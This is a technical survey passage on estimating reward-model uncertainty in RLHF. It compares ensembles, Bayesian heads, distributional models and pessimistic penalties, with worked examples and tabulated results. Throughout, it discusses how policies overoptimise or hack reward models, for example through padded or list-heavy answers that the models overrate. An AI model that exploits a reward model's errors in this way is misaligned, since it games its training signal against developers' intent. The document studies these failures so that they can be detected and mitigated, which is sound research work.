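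Estimators that need less compute share most of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. A head ensemble freezes the whole language model and trains several small networks on its final representation. Dropout sampling switches off random units and measures how much the score varies between draws. The last two rows of the table list Bayesian methods, which are explained below.

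| Estimator | What the developer trains | Work to score a response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | $K$ complete reward models | $K$ full passes |
| LoRA ensemble | $K$ sets of corrections to one network | $K$ full passes |
| Head ensemble | $K$ small heads on a frozen network | One full pass |
| Dropout before the last layer | One model | One full pass and $K$ final layers |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on a frozen network | One full pass and a matrix product |
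| Laplace approximation on LoRA weights | One model, then the curvature of its loss | One full pass and a gradient |

Heads that share a representation can end up computing nearly the same function. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators for reward models, therefore penalises each head for moving far from its random starting weights. The penalty preserves the heads' initial differences wherever the data don't remove them.

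The spread of raw scores across models can also be meaningless, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. The models make identical predictions, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score is 3.5. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$ to centre the scores. This pushes both models towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation towards zero. A developer could instead measure the spread of score differences, since a constant added to both of a model's scores cancels out.

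### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head needs only one model. The score is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the frozen network's representation of the prompt and response. Before training, the weights $\theta$ have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The Laplace approximation treats their distribution after training as normal too, centred on the best-fitting weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of

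$$H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_{w,i} - z_{l,i})(z_{w,i} - z_{l,i})^\top + \lambda I.$$

The sum runs over the comparisons, and $z_{w,i} - z_{l,i}$ is the winner's representation minus the loser's. The weight $w_i$ is 0.25 for a pair with equal scores and 0.10 for a pair 2 points apart. *RewardUQ* sets every $w_i$ to 1, which lets a developer update $H$ by simple addition when new comparisons arrive. The uncertainty is

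$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Take two features, correctness and length, with $\lambda = 1$ and $w_i = 1$. In each of 100 comparisons, the winner is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the loser. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}101 & 100\\ 100 & 101\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a new pair that differs by $(1,1)$, the uncertainty about the score difference is 0.10. For a short correct answer compared with a long incorrect one, which differ by $(1,-1)$, it is 1.41, the same as before any training. Another 10,000 comparisons like those in the training data would reduce the first uncertainty to 0.01 and leave the second unchanged. Uncertainty also grows with the size of the difference in the direction that the data never covered, reaching 4.24 for $(3,-3)$.

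The fitted head gives correctness and length equal weights, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for the short correct answer. The uncertainty estimate shows that this prediction comes from missing data, so the estimate can detect a failure of latent overlap, at least when both features appear in $z$. One comparison between a short correct answer and a long incorrect one would lower the uncertainty from 1.41 to 0.82.

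A single score can be much more uncertain than the difference between two scores. Answers at $(2,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ each have a score uncertainty of about 1.4, but they differ by $(1,1)$, so the uncertainty of the difference between their scores is only 0.10. The head can therefore rank the two answers with near certainty even though each score is very uncertain. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each response separately, then subtracts the bottom of one from the top of the other to get the largest plausible difference. This overstates the uncertainty whenever the two scores share an error.

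A linear head treats the representation as fixed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights throughout the network. The formula is the same except that the gradient of the score with respect to those weights replaces $z$. The paper tests this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and 12,500 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The uncertainty penalty grew as best-of-n selected more strongly for high scores, as expected if selection favours responses unlike the training data.

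### Disagreement between judges

Ensembles also give a way to separate a lack of data from noise in the labels. If a model with weights $\theta$ predicts a preference with probability $p_\theta$, the variance of the label $L$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big].$$

The variance of the predictions is epistemic, and the remaining term is aleatoric. If two models both predict 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. An ensemble whose models share a mistake will underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes that most methods fail to separate the two kinds cleanly in large language models.

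Some of what looks like noise comes from differences that the reward model never receives as input, such as the judge's identity, mood and instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these differences hidden context. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss averages over hidden context by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others.

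The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Without regularisation, the gradient of the loss is then zero only if every response $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b).$$

The left side increases with $r(a)$, so the response with the larger sum on the right must have the higher reward.

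Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most judges prefer A. If C had never appeared in the data, A would have come first. Judges can also gain by misreporting. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

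Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students. If mentioning it lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80 per cent of users who are well off and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20 per cent, the average gain is 3.2 units, yet 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Ordinary preference learning does recover it if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and that distribution isn't too unusual.

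### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and minimises

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another outputs probabilities for a fixed set of score values. Neither measures epistemic uncertainty, because the spread would remain even with unlimited data.

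Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset without giving the model a label for whether a judge was rating helpfulness or harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria. They then scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output.

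| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score values, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
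| Fixed score values, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by their average score, the distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model trained on the same data. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores, which penalises a response that does badly on either objective.

This caution doesn't always protect the minority. In the Pell Grant example, the 1st percentile of utility is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for omitting it, so the cautious choice is to omit it. But subtracting 20 from low-income students' utilities for both responses would leave every comparison unchanged while lowering the 1st percentile for omitting the grant to −20, and the cautious choice would then be to mention it. Comparisons can't determine which set of utilities is right.

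Numerical ratings carry more information than comparisons. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train a model called URM on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute it outputs a mean and a standard deviation. They tried two losses. Maximum likelihood rewards a standard deviation that matches the variation in the ratings. The alternative draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the rating $R$. Averaged over draws, that distance is

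$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 0$ however much the ratings vary.

Yet the squared-error version was more accurate. Starting from a strong Skywork reward model that scored 92.5 per cent on RewardBench, it reached 92.9, compared with 92.0 for a head without a distribution and 91.7 for the maximum-likelihood version. The three ranked in the same order when training started from a weaker model. The random draws may have helped by acting as a regulariser, so URM's benchmark score is poor evidence that its variances measure disagreement. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs and take the largest gap between their rewards.

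QRM predicts quantiles of the ratings instead of a mean and variance. To learn the 10th percentile, quantile regression applies a penalty of 0.9 for each point by which a prediction is too high and 0.1 for each point by which it is too low. Quantiles can describe lopsided or two-peaked distributions, which suits ratings from judges who split into groups with different opinions.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts a Beta distribution on the preference probability. Its model reads up to 16 example comparisons in its prompt and outputs a mean and a concentration, where a higher concentration means more certainty. The examples raised its RM-Bench accuracy from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. But at the optimum of the training loss with a uniform prior, the concentration is $2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$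 is a constant. This value doesn't depend on whether the new pair resembles the training data, so it shouldn't be relied on to flag unfamiliar input.

### A reward built from non-negative factors

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) model both kinds of uncertainty in one network. Their reward is $\theta^\top\Phi$, where $\theta$ measures how strongly a response shows each of about 1,000 factors and $\Phi$ holds a weight for each factor that applies to all responses. Both are random and non-negative, with priors that favour values near zero. The spread of $\theta$ represents ambiguity in the judgement, and the spread of $\Phi$ represents uncertainty about the factors' weights.

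The table shows accuracy for Gemma-2B models after training on 40,000 comparisons. The last three columns are tests on other datasets.

| Reward model | Same source | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| Non-negative | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |

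With a newer base model and 400,000 comparisons, the method's advantage over the ordinary reward model shrank to between 1.8 and 3.0 points. It added 1.3 per cent to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model, far less than an ensemble would. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Duan and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, which drives the weights of unhelpful factors towards zero. These results show that the reward model is more accurate, but they do not show that its uncertainty is high where it makes errors.

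### Testing the estimates

*RewardUQ* directly tests four ways of estimating uncertainty: a 20-head ensemble, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 draws on a DPO policy's implicit reward, and a Bayesian linear head. All were trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). They were then tested on RewardBench. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

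One of the metrics is the usual calibration error. Another applies to the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability, and measures how far observed frequencies fall outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 would never fail this test, so a useful metric must also reward narrow intervals. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' score intervals don't overlap, and ranks estimators by

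$$\frac{C_T}{A + 0.2(1-A)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-A) + 0.2A}.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C_T$ is the share of all pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, and $C_F$ is the share that it ranks confidently but wrongly. With $A = 0.8$, $C_T = 0.5$ and $C_F = 0.05$, the score is 0.46.

The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. Model size and starting model mattered more than the estimator. The two methods with frozen representations improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also adapt the representation. Gains shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration errors were mostly below 10 per cent for all four methods, although the head ensemble's bounds became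 much less reliable at 32 billion parameters.

The practical advice is to start from a model already trained to judge responses, which most earlier work did not do. But the ranking score also rewards accuracy, so a model with 90 per cent accuracy and zero-width intervals would score 0.62, well above the 0.46 in the example, without estimating any uncertainty. The Skywork models had also been trained on roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the new datasets supplied. Part of the result may therefore arise because more preference data makes a better reward model.

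Good calibration over a whole benchmark also doesn't guarantee useful comparisons within one prompt. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence measures that match average accuracy well but often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which best-of-n needs them to do. *RewardUQ* didn't train any policies, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the effects of reinforcement learning, so its rankings may not carry over to policy training.

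### Detecting unfamiliar responses

A developer can also add a detector for unfamiliar input without changing the reward model. LeVine and colleagues found that unfamiliar responses were generally easier to detect than unfamiliar prompts. This is useful because unfamiliar responses also lowered accuracy more in their translation test. Miao and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to find exploitative responses. Its formula resembles the Bayesian linear head's, but its matrix describes how typical responses vary instead of how preferred responses differ from rejected ones.

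Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. They then use the prediction error as the measure of uncertainty:

$$u(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the activation vector from a chosen layer and $P$ is the prediction. The small network never learns to predict activations for unusual responses, so its error on them should be larger. Training it requires prompts but no preference labels.

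The typical responses came from the policy, not from the reward model's training data, so the error measures how unusual a response is for that policy. The error only indirectly measures whether the reward model has learned to judge the response. An unusual response may also be excellent, such as a correct solution that uses a method the policy rarely uses.

### When unfamiliar responses look familiar

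All these estimators can fail if the network represents a new case as an old one. Suppose the pharmacy's reward model represents a question about a child's dose the same way as one about an adult's. A Bayesian linear head will then give low uncertainty, because $z$ lies where the data are plentiful. Every head in an ensemble will receive the same familiar input, and a detector based on activations will not flag the question. The uncertainty estimate may be right for the features the network computes but miss the relevant difference between a child and an adult.

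The non-negative reward model has a similar problem. A response that activates few factors gets a low reward with little spread, even when this is because no factor describes it. The low reward is harmless if the response is bad, but the small spread does not show that the score is a guess.

Two results suggest that features matter as much as this argument implies. In *RewardUQ*, the estimators with frozen representations did worst when those representations came from a general-purpose model. Yu and colleagues compared their detector, which predicts the reward model's activations, with one that predicts the outputs of a random network. They used each detector to choose the least unusual of 512 answers to each school maths problem. Accuracy was 79.8 per cent with their detector and 72.9 per cent with the random-network version, compared with 71.2 per cent when they chose answers by the reward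 model's own scores.

Training more of each ensemble member separately should help, since fully separate members can learn different features. In their paper on Bayesian reward models, Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that last-layer ensembles bring limited improvements, while LoRA ensembles do about as well as full ones in best-of-n sampling. They also cite evidence that a policy can exploit all members of an ensemble at once, which could happen if the members share an error.

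A developer can test an uncertainty estimator by removing a subject, such as children's doses, from the training data and checking whether uncertainty rises on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. The test should include pairs whose responses differ only in a decisive detail, such as 5 mg or 50 mg, because a network can most easily represent those responses as the same.

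## Does penalising uncertain rewards prevent overoptimisation?

Pessimism lowers a response's reward in proportion to the uncertainty of its score, so the policy gains less from responses that the reward model can't score reliably. In small experiments, this has prevented or delayed overoptimisation when the reward models made different errors. It helps much less with errors that all the reward models share, and too strong a penalty can also discourage good responses.

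### Why should an uncertain score count for less?

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers to one question. Half are familiar to the reward model, with a true reward of 1 and a scoring error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The other half are unfamiliar, with a true reward of 0 and an error whose standard deviation is 1. The errors average zero in both groups, but the highest-scoring unfamiliar answer will score about 3.0 and the highest-scoring familiar one about 1.3. Best-of-n, which keeps the answer with the highest score, will therefore almost always keep a bad one. If the developer subtracts three times the standard deviation of each answer's error from its score, the top unfamiliar score falls to roughly 0 and the top familiar score to roughly 1, and a familiar answer wins about 98 per cent of the time.

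The penalty works here because uncertainty differs between answers to the same question. Subtracting the same amount from every answer would change nothing.

### Three rules and the formula behind them

With an ensemble of reward models, a developer has to turn several scores into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

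- The mean rule averages the scores. It is not pessimistic, since one model that badly overrates a response still raises the average.
- The minimum rule takes the lowest score, which is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.
- The variance rule takes the mean and subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable $r$, whose distribution might be the spread of scores in an ensemble. An imagined adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The worst case is

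$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-r/\beta)\big].$$

The derivation is the same as the earlier one for the worst mixture of training examples, with $-r$ in place of the loss and $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. When $\beta$ is very large, changing the weights is penalised so heavily that the adversary leaves them as they are, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

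If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −3, the mean score is 1, the minimum is −3 and the variance (dividing by ten) is 4.

| $\beta$ | Exact value | Variance rule | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 | 1.94 |

At $\beta = 10$ the two dissenting models receive 29 per cent of the weight, up from 20, and the variance rule is almost exact. At $\beta = 1$ they receive 97 per cent. Below $\beta = 0.5$ the variance rule gives a value below −3, the lowest score from any model, so no weighted average of the ten scores could be that low.

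The last column comes from a Bayesian derivation in the same paper. It averages $\exp(r/\beta)$, the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability, over the possible rewards. This gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, which raises the reward of an uncertain response above its mean, because the exponential gives more weight to possible high scores than to low ones. Averaging the training objective instead would give the mean reward. So pessimism needs a reason beyond uncertainty itself, such as the selection effect above or a wish to limit the worst case.

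Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's penalty weight equal to the weight on the KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. They acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and needn't be equal. In practice the weights probably shouldn't be equal, because a KL weight of 0.01, which worked well in one of the experiments below, would make $\lambda$ 50, and a variance of only 0.1 would then lower a response's reward by 5 points.

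They also recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even their variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. But the exact formula never gives a value below the lowest score, which matters when $\beta$ is small.

### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated the overoptimisation experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses for 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data from different random seeds. The main results came from proxies with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

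The best-of-n experiments drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Under the minimum and variance rules, the gold reward never declined, with or without flipped labels. The mean rule led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with flipped ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. Pessimism and the KL penalty therefore seem to complement each other, perhaps because PPO moves the policy much further than best-of-n does, into regions where the ensemble's disagreement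 is less reliable.

The gains persisted with larger reward models and more data. But the experiment favoured ensembles in one respect. The same network labelled the data and measured the results, so a bias in the labels could never show up as a loss of quality. Real judges have such biases, and every model in an ensemble learns them.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on familiar data was almost identical across these models, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of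 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

Reward models that shared a pretraining run were more alike and tended to overrate the same responses. The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. The ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3 per cent, and the one with separate pretraining reached 90 per cent. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Using the minimum score was generally worse than the alternatives, but the differences between methods were small.

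Even separate pretraining left some errors in place. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of lists among its answers rose to roughly 50 per cent, both under the ensemble and under three of its five members. In the preference data, only about 8 per cent of responses were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. The reward models had therefore made the same mistake when extrapolating beyond the data, rather than simply copying a correlation from it. Summaries also doubled in length, while policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

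Like averaging, the minimum and variance rules cannot remove an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a list by 1 point, the minimum rises by 1, the variance stays the same, and the result of the exact formula rises by 1 for any value of $\beta$. The evaluation can also miss a shared error. These policies showed more overoptimisation when scored by a judge model that had not been trained on the same preference data than when scored by the larger reward model.

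*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) formalises this as a theorem about the mean rule. It treats an ensemble as a random sample of the reward models that a training procedure could produce. As the ensemble grows, the quality of the optimal policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all those models, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. If the models' errors average to zero for every response, the limit is the quality of a policy trained on the gold reward. Otherwise, the ensemble converges on a reward that still contains the models' shared error.

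The rate offers limited reassurance because the constant multiplying it can be as large as $\exp(2R/\beta)/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest possible score. With $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about $10^{27}$. The theorem explains the pattern in earlier results, but the paper's experiments don't include ensembles, so it gives developers no guidance on how many models to train.

Reducing an ensemble's computation doesn't address the errors its members share. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads on one network and used the lowest score. With PPO, this did about as well on gold reward as three separate reward models. But those three models had the same pretraining, so they already had in common much of what should differ between ensemble members.

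### One worst case for the whole policy

The three rules evaluate each response separately, which amounts to assuming that the reward model makes the most damaging error on every response at once. A single reward model often can't make all of those errors together. For example, one that gives too much weight to length overrates long answers but underrates short ones.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this to make pessimism milder. Their method, AdvPO, treats the reward as a linear function of the network's last-layer representation $z$ and considers all the weights that are plausible given the data. It then trains the policy against the one set of plausible weights that is worst for its average reward. Let $g$ be the average representation of the policy's responses minus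 that of a set of reference responses, such as answers that annotators approved. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r] - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $b$ sets the degree of caution, and $M$ summarises the training data, much as $H$ does for the Bayesian linear head.

Averaging before measuring the uncertainty makes the penalty smaller. Suppose the pharmacy company's reward model is unsure how much length matters, and the policy writes longer answers than the reference to half the questions and shorter ones to the other half. Penalising each response separately would affect every answer, but AdvPO's penalty would be zero because the differences in length cancel out in $g$. A zero penalty is right for average quality, but it doesn't protect the users who receive overlong answers.

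Miao and colleagues justify their Mahalanobis penalty, described earlier, by a similar worst-case argument, but apply it to each response separately.

In a test with a gold reward model, PPO overoptimised on both dialogue and summaries, while AdvPO kept a high gold reward and stayed closer to the starting policy. The researchers then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

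| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Three smaller reward models, penalty on each response | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries comes from the reference responses, which were high quality for that task. Its lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than penalising each response, but the table doesn't isolate the benefit. The versions that penalise each response had no reference responses, and the table doesn't compare them with AdvPO without references.

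### Learning less from noisy scores

Another option is to leave the reward alone and let the policy move less where the reward is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each response's term in the KL penalty by the variance of its score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

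They state that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta\sigma^2)$, but this is true only if every response has the same variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If a response has a very large variance, the fraction is close to zero and the response ends up at $1/e$, or 37 per cent, of its original probability, almost regardless of its score. The policy can't exploit such a response, but it doesn't abandon it either.

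Most experiments train one policy, or a few, per method. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 with each method in each of seven settings, so they could measure the risk of a bad outcome. In one setting, they used ten reward models with 2 billion parameters to score responses from GPT-2, and measured the results with a larger reward model. With ordinary PPO, 29 per cent of policies did no better than the starting policy, compared with 5 per cent with the variance-weighted penalty. Average reward did not differ significantly (0.31 for PPO and 0.34 with the penalty). In the other six settings the risk also fell, from 36 to 7 per cent in one of the best cases and from 48 to 41 per cent in the worst, and average reward again stayed the same.

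So the method makes results more dependable but not better on average. In those six settings, however, a language model gave an interval for each response's score. Training used a random point in the interval and evaluation used the midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero by design, so these settings did not include shared bias.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and trains on each one's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. In the paper's example, a group of four responses has an average score of 9. A padded response scores 20 and gets an advantage of 1.66, while a good, concise one scores 8 and gets −0.15, so training discourages the good response.

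The reward model predicts quantiles of the rating and derives an interval from them. A calibration step then sets the intervals just wide enough to cover 90 per cent of held-out ratings. Responses with wider intervals get smaller advantages, because the formula multiplies each advantage by $s^2/(s^2 + v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the noise variance implied by the response's interval and $s^2$ is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. The formula also measures each score's distance from the group average in units of $s$.

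This shrinks the influence of the padded response but still leaves the good one with a negative advantage, because the group's average includes the score of 20. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others. The padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, while the good one's falls from −0.15 to −0.22. A natural correction would be to weight the average by reliability as well.

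Pan and colleagues report results only for the reward model, although their abstract also mentions less reward hacking and better alignment. For the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, their predictions explained 54.3 per cent of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4 per cent on UltraFeedback and 98.5 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods reached 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 per cent. The coverage guarantee holds only for responses like those in the calibration set, and a policy soon begins to produce different ones during training.

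### Pessimism without a separate penalty

A developer can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes a reward model this way, then trains policies with PPO, with and without a KL penalty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one. When the reward model was an ordinary one, the policy trained without the penalty exploited its errors. If the result for pessimistic reward models holds more widely, they could be used without a KL penalty, which has the drawback of restricting the policy even where the reward model is right.

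DPO's policy implies a reward model, so there is no separate one to adjust. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, assume that the true reward of each response lies within $\kappa$ of the estimate, and train for the worst case, which is the estimate minus $\kappa$. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(-\kappa/\beta)$ and then renormalised. A developer can apply this adjustment to a finished model without retraining it.

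The method derives $\kappa$ from the network of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose judges compared answers A and B 100 times, and B and C once. The formula would then give C about twice the penalty of A or B. In a small grid world with uneven data, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut constraint violations by 73 per cent.

The formula requires a chain of comparisons linking all the responses to a prompt, but most preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt. The researchers therefore used a score for how ambiguous each comparison was when they tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was 58 per cent both before and after they applied the score. If the score is the same for every response to a prompt, as their description suggests, it cancels out when the probabilities are renormalised, and the policy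 doesn't change.

χPO makes DPO more cautious by changing its implicit reward from $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right).$$

χPO in effect adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the reference model's responses, to the usual KL penalty. The extra term penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. To give a response an implicit reward $4.6\beta$ higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same, DPO makes it 100 times as likely as before, while χPO makes it about 4 times as likely. χPO needs no estimate of uncertainty, because it treats any response that was rare under the reference model as risky. Rarity is a crude proxy for uncertainty, since a rare response can be easy to judge.

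### When caution blocks good answers

A penalty on uncertainty can lower the scores of unfamiliar answers whether they are mistakes or improvements. Suppose a new kind of answer has a true reward of 3, and the ensemble gives it a mean score of 3 with a variance of 4. A standard answer has a mean score of 1.5 with a variance of 0.1. If the penalty is the variance multiplied by $\lambda = 0.5$, the new answer scores 1.0 and the standard one 1.45, so the policy learns to prefer the worse answer, even though the mean alone would have ranked them correctly.

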